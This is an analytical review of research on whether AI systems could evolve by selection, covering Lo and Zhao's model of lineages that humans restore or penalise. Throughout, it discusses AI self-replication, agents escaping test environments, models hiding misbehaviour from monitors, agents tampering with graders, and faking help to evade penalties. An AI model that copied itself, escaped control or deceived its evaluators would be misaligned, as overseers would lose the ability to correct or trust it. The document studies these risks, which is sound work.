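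He thinks it could happen quickly, since a program might produce modified copies hundreds of times an hour. He also doubts that the usual sources of cooperation would prevent it. AI systems are not our kin, and although even selfish people need others to achieve their goals, AI systems might eventually need nobody. Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because the machines would need human help, and that reason would then no longer apply.

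Hendrycks uses "selfish" for behaviour that spreads an organism's or system's own information, often at the expense of others, whatever its intentions. In this sense, a lion is selfish when it kills another male's cubs, and an AI system is often selfish when it takes over somebody's job. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his paper, also applies the word to AI systems that help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable ones. By this standard, a tractor that a farmer buys to replace labourers is selfish too. Such a broad definition makes it easy to conclude that AI will be selfish, but that conclusion gives little evidence of whether AI will deceive anyone or resist being switched off.

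Hendrycks does predict those more specific traits, and his example of the two firms gives a reason for them. The reason holds only if the people who choose between agents can't see the crimes or don't object to them.

### Selection with a breeder

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two different senses. Lewontin's conditions can hold when people decide which variants reproduce, but the tendency towards selfishness comes from blind selection, in which nobody decides. For example, a breeder who never breeds from dogs that bite meets Lewontin's conditions and gets gentler dogs.

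Boudry and Friederich use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of "Darwinian spaces", which places populations along several dimensions rather than sorting them into those that evolve by natural selection and those that don't. The dimensions include how accurately offspring inherit traits and how much an individual's success depends on its own features rather than luck. Empires are a marginal case because they leave no clear offspring. Most computer viruses are also marginal, because they copy themselves but hardly vary.

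AI systems differ from textbook cases of Darwinian evolution. Developers borrow ideas from their rivals, so an improvement soon appears in many lineages, and the lineage that had it first may gain no lasting lead. Developers also make large redesigns, whereas organisms mostly change in small steps. The most important difference, according to Boudry and Friederich, is that people use foresight to choose what to try and what to keep. Developers built GPT-5, for example; it did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. Biologists usually call animals domesticated when people control their reproduction, and by that standard AI is domesticated.

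Competition might still force companies to breed AI that none of them wants. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power both became safer under competition. Airlines have reason to fear accidents and security failures, and the legal settlements after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. But Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has too many uses for regulators to list every possible failure in advance, and that engineers understand aircraft much better than they understand AI models.

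The two cases also differ in who suffers. Airline passengers pay for the flight and die if it crashes, so they have a strong reason to select for safety. In Hendrycks's example, the firm profits from its agent's undetected crimes while other people bear the loss. Breeders who control reproduction can select for the traits they want, and Boudry and Friederich themselves point out that people have bred dogs for aggression and that an army could breed AI to kill. Whether an AI system is aligned depends on what the people it affects would want, and those people are often not the ones selecting it.

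### Evolvable AI

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. Their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, introduces "evolvable AI", meaning systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from open competition and human control erodes. Boudry and Friederich make much the same distinction between domesticated and feral AI, but Müller, Szathmáry and Steels are less confident that AI will stay domesticated.

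Some of the evidence about ecosystems comes from Tierra, a digital world Tom Ray designed more than 30 years ago. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes how self-copying programs competed there for memory and processing time, with no goal set by a person. Parasites evolved that skipped resource-intensive steps in copying and took what they needed from neighbouring programs. Hosts evolved resistance, and cheats later invaded groups of cooperating programs. Tierra shows that the cheating biologists expect among organisms can also evolve in software once people stop selecting the programs, but it can't show how likely people are to stop.

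Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that domestication is a poor guide to AI because breeders chose traits, such as higher milk yield, that did not help animals escape. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says that developers select AI for intelligence, which makes it better at deceiving people and escaping their control.

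Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so playing better would not help it escape. An agent that writes code and uses the internet has abilities it would need in order to escape. Boudry's argument is stronger as a point about motives, since a system able to escape may have no tendency to do so.

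The *PNAS* paper also warns that imperfect control selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose security software removes 99 per cent of ordinary self-copying programs in each round, but only half of those that hide well. The ratio of hidden to ordinary programs then rises 50-fold each round. If one program in 10,000 hides well at the start, about one in 200 does so after the first round, one in five after the second and more than nine in ten after the third. This happens only if the programs control their own copying and their copies inherit the ability to hide. Retiring a chatbot creates no such pressure, because the chatbot cannot copy itself.

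### Inheriting what a system has learned

An AI model's descendants can inherit what it learned, because developers can copy its trained weights, whereas a blacksmith's children do not inherit the muscles the blacksmith built up at work. This inheritance of acquired traits, which biologists call Lamarckian after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, could make AI evolve much faster than organisms.

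Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare the speeds in a mathematical model. Members of a lineage choose between two actions, and conditions that they all share determine which action succeeds in each generation. If the first action succeeds with probability *p*, the lineage grows fastest in the long run when a proportion *p* of its members choose it. A lineage whose members all made the same choice would die out the first time that choice failed. When a proportion *f* choose the first action instead, the lineage loses growth equal to

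*p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)]

which is zero only when *f* equals *p*.

Under Darwinian evolution, *f* is fixed within each lineage, and better lineages gradually replace worse ones. This can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour starts out rare. Under Lamarckian evolution, members of a lineage also learn and pass on their improvements. Under what Lo and Zhao call agent-directed evolution, members generate several variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. If learning is effective enough, Lamarckian evolution is faster than Darwinian, and agent-directed evolution is faster still.

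Speed does not help if the evaluation has the wrong target. If *p* is 0.8 but the evaluator treats 0.5 as ideal, trying more variants only brings the lineage to 0.5 sooner. There the formula gives a loss of 0.19 (using natural logarithms), or about 18 per cent less growth in each generation. Natural selection can eventually correct the population's behaviour, though perhaps slowly, but it favours whatever makes a lineage grow, which need not be good for people.

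The controls proposed in the *PNAS* paper therefore target reproduction and heredity as well as behaviour. The Brighter Side of News lists human approval before a system can deploy or host itself, checks on the origin of merged models and of adapters (small add-on sets of weights), and routine tests that make deception a disadvantage. Szathmáry's institute says that central human control of reproduction must be "absolute and complete". Such control is no longer possible for models whose weights anyone can already download. According to the paper, however, current AI systems still depend on people to maintain them, and deployment rules still limit open-ended evolution.

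### The dispute of July 2026

Boudry condensed his essay into a letter to *PNAS*, which published it in July with a reply. One issue was who does the selecting. The April paper had argued that when users, hobbyists and competitors can all copy and modify models, the result looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answers that medieval crops and dogs also had thousands of independent breeders. He thinks having many breeders makes it less likely that all AI will turn out selfish, because breeders want different things. He compares the harm from a system bred to hold people's attention or evade filters to the harm from cigarettes, which comes from human aims.

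This fairly answers the claim that such selection is blind, but it does little to protect the people harmed. Having many breeders also weakens sanctions. A soybean can restrict every poor nodule on its own roots, but a company that withdraws a dangerous model cannot stop others from adapting copies they already have.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) object in *Reply to Boudry* that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people can judge complex AI only by its behaviour and tests may miss rare failures. For example, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of missing a fault that appears in one task out of 10,000. If the model then does a million tasks a day, the fault will appear about 100 times daily.

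Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also worked for millennia without any knowledge of genetics. The comparison is accurate but not entirely reassuring. As he and Friederich had already noted, potato breeders sometimes revived dormant genes and produced poisonous plants. AI models pose a further problem because some can recognise a test and may behave differently during it, which a potato cannot do.

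Boudry and Friederich had also argued that the fear of AI faking obedience is circular, because only an already selfish system would have a reason to hide its selfishness. That is a good objection to selection as the sole explanation. But training might produce weak selfishness by accident, and developers who removed only the systems they caught would then favour the ones that hid it better. This would be Darwinian only if the selfishness built up over many generations without the developers finding an effective response, and Boudry and Friederich see no compelling reason to expect that.

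The reply also cites two studies of AI systems copying themselves. In one, systems did so without explicit prompting, and in the other they made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in the computers that hosted them. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities, but think such abilities could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. They appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious harm.

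Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm, and cites the deaths from air pollution caused by countries burning fossil fuels instead of using nuclear power. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. The two sides disagree mainly about how near the danger is, and much less about whether to prevent it.

### What happens when AI goes feral?

Domestication can be incomplete, and it can end. Most house cats choose their own mates, so they are only partly domesticated if domestication means that people control breeding. Feral dogs breed without people, but a reader of Boudry's first essay pointed out that they still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. AI systems that began to reproduce without supervision would likewise start with the traits developers had given them.

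Those traits would last only as long as selection did not act against them. Boudry thinks it would take thousands of generations of blind selection to produce a desire for dominance or self-preservation. That many generations of dogs would take millennia, but software that reproduced once an hour would go through a thousand generations in six weeks. Lethal mutations could slow the process, as they did in the self-replicating language models, and helpfulness might survive if people gave helpful systems more computing power.

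Boudry expects security experts to contain feral AI, much as they have contained computer viruses for decades. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. One reason is that parasites usually need their hosts, but feral AI might not need people once it could get electricity and hardware without them.

In 2026 some AI agents left their test environments and broke into outside computer systems. Readers of Boudry cited this as evidence against him. Müller and colleagues can infer from it that containment is already imperfect. Boudry can answer that escaped agents would evolve only if they also left copies that differed, passed on their differences and survived at different rates.

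In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose checking for those features before an AI system is released. Their assessment covers five properties: whether a system can create new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist in later versions, what makes them vary, what selects among the variants, and what access the system has to the outside world. They would also require developers to keep records of each system's lineage. Most of their proposed thresholds are rules, such as a ban on agents acquiring cloud computing on their own, and the paper doesn't specify how much evolvability is too much. But their list distinguishes an escape from the start of a lineage. An agent that breaks out of a test has shown that it can reach the outside world, but investigators would still have to check the other four properties.

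## Would AI that depends on humans evolve to help them?

If natural selection acted on AI lineages, they could exploit people while depending on them completely, although Butler thought machines would be kind to people for as long as they needed them. Rhizobia also need their host plant, but a cheating strain can still spread unless the plant sanctions it.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, which Lo and Zhao released as a draft in November 2026, is the fullest attempt to work out when AI would evolve to help the humans it depends on. It puts the comparison with mutualism into equations, so readers can see which assumptions each conclusion needs.

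### The parts of the model

In the model, an individual is an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power that is enough to run one copy of a standard AI model. Instances that inherit the same way of behaving, such as those of one model family, form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts about three months to a year, so 25 to 120 AI generations fit into one human generation.

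In each generation, an instance either uses everything it earns to create more instances or gives up part of its earnings to provide a service to people. Lo and Zhao call providing the service "aligned" behaviour, but they define it by what an instance does, not why, so "helpful" is a safer word. The inherited trait is *f*, the share of a lineage's instances that help.

The instances of a lineage also run on the same weights and infrastructure, so one fault, power shortage or coordinated shutdown can stop them all. The number of instances can be large. In September 2026, OpenAI reported running about 10,000 AI agents at once on a single mathematical problem. After such a failure, an instance has descendants only if people restore it or the lineage can restore itself.

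| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *p* | The probability of a shared failure in each AI generation |
| *c* | The cost of helping, as a fraction of an instance's normal earnings |
| *s* | Targeting accuracy: people restore a helpful instance with probability *s* and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s* |
| *r* | 2*s* − 1, the difference between those two probabilities |
| *h*ₕ | Human restoration capacity: the descendants an instance gains after a failure if people restore it |
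| *h*ₐ | Autonomous restoration capacity: the descendants it has after a failure without any human help |

When *s* is one half, people treat helpful and unhelpful instances alike. When *s* is 1, they never make a mistake.

### Benefits that every lineage shares

Suppose two lineages of AI start with 1,000 instances each. Every instance in one lineage helps people, which leaves that lineage 10 per cent smaller after each generation than it would otherwise be. The help makes people richer, so they buy 20 per cent more AI of every kind. After one generation, the helpful lineage has grown to 1,080 instances (1,000 × 0.9 × 1.2) and the other to 1,200, so the helpful lineage's share has fallen from 50 per cent to 47. After ten such generations, its share is 26 per cent.

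A larger shared benefit would make no difference, because it multiplies both lineages equally. Lo and Zhao prove more generally that if people restore and reward all AI alike, selection favours giving no help, however much AI needs people. Butler's argument therefore fails as it stands. Help can spread only if helpful lineages get something back that their rivals don't.

The simplest return for helping is a reward in ordinary times. If people give the instances they judge helpful extra resources equal to a fraction *B* of normal earnings, selection favours a fully helpful lineage whenever *rB* is at least *c*. Here *r* is the accuracy of the reward and *c* is the fraction of earnings lost by helping. This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, where *r* is relatedness. If people are right 95 per cent of the time and helping reduces earnings by 10 per cent, a reward of about 11 per cent is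 enough.

### Help as insurance

Even without such rewards, helping can benefit a lineage by insuring it against failures. Suppose that people restore only helpful instances after a shared failure, and that lineages cannot restore themselves. A lineage that never helps grows fastest in ordinary generations but dies out at the first failure. Always helping lets a lineage survive every failure as well as it can, but slows its growth in all the other generations.

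A lineage in which only some instances help can do better than one in which all or none do. If helping reduces the number of copies an instance leaves by 10 per cent, and failures occur in five of 100 generations, a lineage in which half the instances help ends up about five times as large as one in which all do. It keeps only half as many instances after each failure as the fully helpful lineage, but it grows about 5.6 per cent faster in each of the other 95 generations. A lineage in which only a quarter help loses too much at each failure and ends up little more than a third as large as the half-helpful one.

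Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so in the long run selection favours the lineage whose growth has the highest average logarithm. In this simple case, the part of that average that depends on *f* is

*p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *cf*)

It is highest when *p*/*f* = (1 − *p*)*c*/(1 − *cf*), which simplifies to *f* = *p*/*c*. If failures occur in 5 per cent of generations and *c* is 10 per cent, the favoured share is one half.

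People make mistakes, and lineages may be able to restore themselves. With both included, but still without ordinary rewards, the favoured share is

*f*∗ = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*h*ₐ/*h*ₕ)/*r*

If the formula gives a value below 0 or above 1, the share is 0 or 1, respectively. The formula applies when *s* is greater than one half.

The term *p*/*c* is the value of help as insurance, which rises with the risk of failure and falls with the cost of helping. The next term is what help loses because people sometimes restore unhelpful instances by mistake, giving them the insurance free. The last term is what it loses because a lineage that can restore itself has less need of insurance from people. At *p* = 0.05 and *c* = 0.10, the formula gives:

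| Accuracy *s* | *h*ₐ/*h*ₕ | Insurance value | Lost to mistakes | Lost to self-restoration | *f*∗ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 0.95 | about 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0 |

In the last row, selection already favours giving no help, even though the lineage's own capacity is less than half of what people provide. For selection to favour help at these values, people must also be right more than about 74 per cent of the time, even if the lineage has no other means of recovery.

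These requirements resemble the conditions for sanctions in legumes. The plant must detect what each nodule contributes, which corresponds to *s*, and control something the bacteria need, which corresponds to a low *h*ₐ/*h*ₕ. In the model, such control matters only when something goes wrong. If shared failures happened in 1 per cent of generations instead of 5, restoration could sustain help in at most a tenth of instances, so more reliable AI would have less reason to help.

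Lo and Zhao count a coordinated shutdown as a shared failure, so people could in principle raise *p* themselves. They could shut systems down at intervals and restart mainly those that had served them well, much as Civic AI's review dates would. But each shutdown would deprive people of the service, so the more they relied on it, the less willing they would be to shut it down.

### How the conditions erode

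Fertiliser seems to have weakened the partnership between clover and rhizobia by giving the plant another source of nitrogen. An AI lineage could create its own alternative to human help by investing in backups, spare hardware or self-repair. In the model, each unit of earnings given up to help people brings *rh*ₕ/*c* units of restoration after a failure. This equals 9 units when accuracy is 0.95, cost is 0.10 and *h*ₕ is 1.

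Selection favours helping people as long as investment in self-repair brings fewer than 9 units. Above that, selection favours self-repair alone, and the helpful share drops straight from 0.45 to zero. The lineage still gives up about 4.5 per cent of its earnings for protection, but people no longer get any of it. If this is right, people could not predict the change from a record of steady good behaviour.

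Dependence can also fade even if no technology improves. Suppose people have a fixed amount of help to divide among all instances, and a lineage's own capacity is initially 5 per cent of what each instance can get from people. The favoured share is then 0.39. If the AI population grows tenfold, each instance gets a tenth as much human help, *h*ₐ/*h*ₕ rises to 0.5, and the favoured share falls to zero.

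Dilution eventually ends help for good if AI can keep growing without people. Otherwise, the AI population cannot grow without limit, and help may return when failures shrink it. Dilution applies only to help people must ration, such as electricity, chips or engineers' time. A software patch can restore a million copies as easily as one, as Lo and Zhao assume elsewhere in the paper.

The last weakness is that people may not check what an AI system has really done, because checking takes effort and those who never check also benefit when AI becomes more helpful. The model has one type of person who checks and another who treats all AI alike, and children inherit their parents' type. If the benefits are fully shared, the checkers have fewer descendants and eventually disappear, along with helpful AI. If checkers keep some of the benefit, checking can persist, but only once enough people do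 it. With the values used above, and checkers who are right 95 per cent of the time, more than 54 per cent of people must check before selection favours any help.

The genetics is hard to take literally, because people use companies and laws, not inherited dispositions, to decide whether to test software. But the economic problem is real, because a company that tests AI thoroughly pays for the work while its competitors share the benefit of better AI. A public agency could solve this problem by testing AI on everyone's behalf, as food inspectors do with food.

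### Gradual disempowerment

A similar loss of influence could happen without selection among AI lineages. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they cannot run without human work and thought. If AI replaces that work, voting and consumer choice become weaker, and so does the pressure people exert by being needed. One of the paper's examples is the rentier state, which lives on income from oil or another resource. It needs little tax from its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them.

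Both cases resemble dilution. People may contribute as much as ever and still lose influence, because their contribution is a shrinking share of what sustains the system. Kulveit and colleagues add that these losses of influence reinforce one another. For example, a government that depends less on human workers has less reason to protect their place in the economy.

People may also become more dependent on AI, which weakens their control. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao treat the ability to manage without AI as insurance for humans. If keeping that ability reduces a person's expected offspring by 30 per cent, and failures that ruin everyone who relies on AI strike in 10 per cent of human generations, selection favours independence in a third of people. If such failures strike in only 3 per cent of generations, the share falls to a tenth. The penalty people can impose on unhelpful AI shrinks in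 proportion. Lo and Zhao compare this with gradual disempowerment, since nobody has to decide to give up control.

Changes in human heredity would take centuries, but a person can come to rely on AI much faster. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who follows an AI adviser with some probability and otherwise acts as they would have without the advice. That probability rises with use, faster if the messages are flattering or encourage dependence, and falls with disuse. The model leaves out people who use the advice to form their own plan, such as a driver who infers from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead and takes a third route.

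People's reliance on AI could affect whole economies through competition. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against fully autonomous AI. If these teams are more efficient than people working alone, but their output reflects values that people working alone would not have expressed, competition could spread those values through important work.

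Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes the disempowerment worse. In these scenarios, societies move towards catastrophe without serious opposition, but people usually interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. Expectations alone can change the outcome. For example, customers who fear that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

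This is a fair criticism of the scenarios as forecasts, and it also applies to Lo and Zhao's model, in which people never form a movement or pass a law. But people's power to resist often depends on their being needed. A strike works because the employer cannot manage without the strikers, and it would achieve little once AI could do their jobs. Opposition is therefore more likely to succeed early, when the harm is also harder to see.

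### When some help is not enough

Selection may favour some help but still not enough for people to survive. Suppose an unhelpful instance does half as much harm as a helpful one does good. Then at least a third of instances must help for AI to benefit people overall. In the example above, where a lineage has a fifth of people's restoration capacity, selection favours having only 24% of instances help, so AI as a whole would do people more harm than good. If AI could also grow without people, and faster than they did, the human population in the model would shrink towards zero.

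Complete dependence gives people some protection even when AI isn't helpful enough. If an AI lineage can't restore itself at all, a shrinking human population restores fewer failed instances. Further failures then shrink the AI population, and people can recover. Lo and Zhao prove that such AI cannot drive the human population to zero, as long as its effect on human growth is limited. In one simulation the two populations rise and fall in turn, as lynx and hare populations do. A partnership that repeatedly destroys most of the human population would be stable only in the sense that both species persist.

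Between these cases, the result can depend on luck. Lo and Zhao simulated a world in which more people could restore more AI, but AI could also restore itself. In one run, five failures in the first human generation held AI back while the human population grew. This made human help more valuable, and by the fourth human generation enough AI was helpful for the population to keep growing. In another run with the same settings, AI had only one early failure and multiplied before human help had become valuable enough, and the human population declined. People won the race within ten human generations in 52 per cent of 1,000 such runs.

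### Why harsh penalties can backfire

While people control which AI systems get copied, they can refuse to copy those they judge unhelpful, so they don't have to rely on rewards and restoration. Lo and Zhao model this refusal as a penalty that removes a fraction of an instance's descendants. They compare four kinds of AI: one that ignores human interests, one that helps, one that only appears to help, and one that copies itself through channels people don't control.

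In their example, helping costs 10 per cent of growth, faking help costs 15 per cent and escaping costs 20 per cent. The people judging the systems make a mistake 10 per cent of the time, but they never catch the fakers. Growth, as a fraction of what an instance could achieve with no costs or penalties, is then:

| Penalty | Ignores people | Really helps | Fakes help | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
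| 10 per cent | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30 per cent | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90 per cent | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

AI that really helps does best only when the penalty for being unhelpful is between about 12 and 56 per cent. Below that range, unhelpful AI loses less from the penalty than it would by helping. Above it, helpful AI loses so much when judges penalise it by mistake that faking help becomes safer.

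The penalty has an upper limit because the judges sometimes penalise helpful systems by mistake. If they never did, even the heaviest penalty would work, provided that faking took more effort than helping. If faking took less effort, no penalty would favour real help. How much effort faking takes compared with helping therefore matters more than the size of the penalty. The values in the example are assumptions.

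There is evidence that AI systems sometimes fake or evade. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which researchers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour that was visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour and continued it. In a test at OpenAI in 2026, about 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. However, neither case arose from competition between lineages.

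Even a well-chosen penalty works only while people can enforce it. Suppose they lose that control and then treat helpful and unhelpful AI alike, and that a fully helpful lineage produces 5 per cent fewer offspring per generation than an unhelpful one. After 50 AI generations, or roughly one human generation, the helpful lineage's size relative to the unhelpful one would fall to about 8 per cent of its starting value.

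If people continue to favour helpful AI when they restore it, the decline is much slower. In simulations where the helpful share eventually settled between 0.20 and 0.48, it averaged at least 0.87 over the first human generation after control ended. Good behaviour in the early years would therefore be weak evidence that it would last.

### How often would enough AI be helpful?

To see how demanding their conditions are, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of values and counted how often the favoured share of helpful AI exceeded the share people need to survive. They assumed that AI could not restore itself and, at first, that people offered no ordinary rewards. In the baseline draws, the failure risk ranged from 0.1 to 5 per cent per AI generation, the cost of helping from 2 to 50 per cent, and the required share from 10 to 90 per cent.

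| Assumptions | Draws with enough help |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.4% |
| Lower required share (2–20%) | 5.5% |
| More accurate targeting | 10.4% |
| More frequent failures (1–10%) | 11.9% |
| Cheaper help (0.5–5%) | 20.1% |
| All four changes together | 99.7% |
| Baseline with a reward of 20% of normal earnings | 36.4% |

The same exercise produced figures of 2.4 and 99.7 per cent, so pessimists and optimists could both cite it, but neither figure is the probability that humans will survive. Lo and Zhao chose the ranges for illustration because nobody has data from which to estimate most of the values. For example, *p* measures failures that wipe out every unrestored instance of an AI lineage, and there is no record of such failures. Drawing *p* and *c* evenly across their ranges, instead of favouring smaller values, is enough to change the baseline result from 2.4 to 1.5 per cent.

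Having enough helpful AI also doesn't guarantee that both populations survive. Lo and Zhao's coexistence theorem applies only to AI that can grow without people, whereas these draws assume AI that can't recover from a failure without them. Assuming complete dependence makes help more likely to evolve. If AI has even a tenth of people's restoration capacity, selection favours no help at all in 95 per cent of the baseline draws.

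The comparisons are more informative than the percentages. No single improvement raises the baseline above about 20 per cent, while relaxing any three of the four assumptions raises it to between 63 and 89 per cent, so in this model people would have to improve several conditions at once. Ordinary rewards do more than any one of those changes, so steadily rewarding good service may help people more than having the power to decide what to rescue.

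### A model without cheaters

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion through a different argument. The paper proposes "conditional mutualism under governance", in which people and AI both gain while institutions keep the relationship fair and reversible. Chakraborty does not treat AI as a species and claims only a structural similarity: coexistence is more stable when both parties gain, neither can shift all its burdens onto the other, and the environment allows for sanctions and exit.

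His equations track the physical, psychological and social condition of people and AI systems, and each AI system's level of development. Each quantity grows with outside support and with help from the quantities linked to it, while several braking terms slow its growth. The system has a single stable equilibrium if the weakest braking is stronger than the strongest mutual help. The simplest case has one human and one AI quantity, with support and braking both equal to 1 and mutual help equal to *a*. Both quantities then settle at 1/(1 − *a*), as in the 1935 model of two mutualist species, and in both models this equilibrium disappears when *a* reaches 1.

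Chakraborty defines governance as one of the brakes, so the theorem that more governance makes stability easier to achieve follows almost directly from that definition. The penalty for conflict is another brake and has the same effect. Stability here means only that the system returns to a balance after a disturbance, and people could be badly off at that balance.

More seriously, all the quantities change in ways that raise one shared score, which rises with safety, mutual benefit, reversibility and AI development and falls with conflict. No AI system can do better for itself by giving people less, so the equations leave out the problem that makes mutualism hard to explain. Lo and Zhao make the same distinction when they describe Chakraborty's work as a study of balance and stability, and their own as a study of whether selection would favour the behaviour that the balance depends on.

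Chakraborty also simulated four quantities: human viability, AI development, governance and conflict. An index of coexistence reached 0.991 with moderate governance, 0.320 with none and 0.352 with too much. Without governance, AI came to dominate. Excessive governance prevented this but held back AI development. The index counts AI development as good in itself, so someone who valued only human welfare might judge excessive governance less harshly. The excessively governed system also took 85 units of time to recover from a shock to governance, while the moderately governed one recovered from every shock tested within 7.4.

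The outcome also depended on the starting point. Chakraborty tried 1,225 combinations of initial AI development and governance, of which 52.5 per cent led to coexistence, 40.5 per cent to domination by AI and 7.0 per cent to a state in which neither side gained much. Coexistence was most common when AI started out less developed. Since the simulations can end in three different states, the theorem that guarantees a single balance does not cover them.

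Excessive control does harm in both models, but for different reasons. In Lo and Zhao's model, heavy penalties reward deception when the judges make mistakes, while in Chakraborty's, heavy governance suppresses useful development. Their agreement therefore only weakly supports any particular level of regulation.

### The limits of the models

Lo and Zhao's firmest result, which needs no estimates, is that selection works against helping if it lowers a lineage's fitness and people treat helpful and unhelpful lineages the same. Anyone who predicts that dependence will make AI kind therefore has to explain what benefit helpful systems will get that the others won't. The results about how much help would survive depend on quantities that nobody has measured, and Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

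The assumption that instances choose independently is especially doubtful for AI, because copies of a model have the same weights and may all act alike. The half-helpful lineage does well because, when its instances choose independently, some have helped by the time a failure comes. Lo and Zhao show that a lineage whose instances all act together can't spread its risk this way, so selection favours either complete help or none. With a failure risk of 5 per cent, a cost of 10 per cent and an accuracy of 95 per cent, selection favours complete help only while the lineage has less than about 9 per cent of people's restoration capacity. If instances choose independently, some help survives until that share reaches 42 per cent.

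Much of the analysis also assumes that AI reaches the favoured share at once. In Lo and Zhao's simulations of what happens after control ends, AI typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations, to get close to that share. Developers redesign AI systems far more often than that, and their decisions could outweigh the slow selection in the model. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they leave out the organisations that develop and deploy AI and assume AI's effects on the size of the human population instead of deriving them from an account of the economy.

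Chakraborty likewise calls his simulations tests of the model's internal consistency, not measurations of any society. Researchers would need to define quantities such as trust and legitimacy in measurable terms, and his equations don't yet include hidden information or deliberate misrepresentation.

Lo and Zhao's model also leaves out deliberate strategy. Its AI systems inherit a tendency to help or not, as bacteria do, and never reason about the consequences. A more capable system might work out how people decide what to restore and change its behaviour accordingly, or influence the institutions that decide. Targeting accuracy would then depend partly on the AI systems that people were trying to judge.

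## Do AI agents cooperate under the conditions that biology predicts?

Lo and Zhao's model treats helpfulness as an inherited tendency, but researchers can also observe how real AI systems treat each other. They put groups of AI agents (language models that make a series of decisions to complete a task) into the games that biologists and economists use to study cooperation, and vary whether partners meet again, know each other's records or can punish.

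Tit for tat is also possible in these games, since software agents, unlike rhizobia, can remember and recognise individual partners. As in biology, words such as "cooperate" and "punish" imply nothing about motives.

### The donor game

A reputation can make help worthwhile even if the recipient never repays it, because a third party may reward the helper later. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested this with groups of 12 agents, each starting with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, the agents form random pairs of donor and recipient, and the recipient receives twice what the donor gives up. The agents then swap roles and get new partners, so nobody can repay a favour directly. Agents finish with 10 units each if nobody gives anything, and with an average of 30,720 if every donor gives everything. But in any single round, a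 donor is better off keeping its units.

Suppose that helping costs the donor *c* and brings the recipient *b*, and that donors refuse to help anyone they know has refused others. An agent that refuses saves *c*, but loses *b* if its next donor knows about the refusal. If *q* is the probability that the donor knows, helping pays when

*qb* > *c*

This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with knowledge of the recipient's record in place of relatedness. In this experiment *b* is twice *c*, so donors must know that record more than half the time. They see the recipient's latest donation in every round after the first, so the condition holds.

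The theory does not predict that cooperation will always arise, because a donor gets nothing back if nobody else gives. Cooperation can also decay if some agents give to everyone. These agents do as well as more careful donors until free riders appear, but then their donations help the free riders thrive. One remedy is a norm under which refusing a free rider does not damage the refuser's reputation. To apply it, a donor has to know whom the recipient refused, so Vallinder and Hughes showed donors a chain of up to three earlier donations.

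After each game, the richer half of the agents survived, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading those of the survivors. This continued for ten generations, with five runs for each model. Groups built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more cooperative in three of their five runs. Groups built on GPT-4o became slightly poorer in all five, and those built on Gemini 1.5 Flash showed little lasting improvement. In those three Claude runs, the first generation gave away at least 50 per cent of its resources on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. This fits the idea that both giving and refusing can sustain themselves, although five runs are too few to locate a threshold. Claude's gains also shrank when donors saw only the recipient's last donation, as the theory suggests.

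Vallinder and Hughes also let donors punish recipients by spending units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Adding this option raised average resources in the Claude groups, which hardly ever used it, and lowered them in the Gemini groups, which punished in 14 per cent of encounters.

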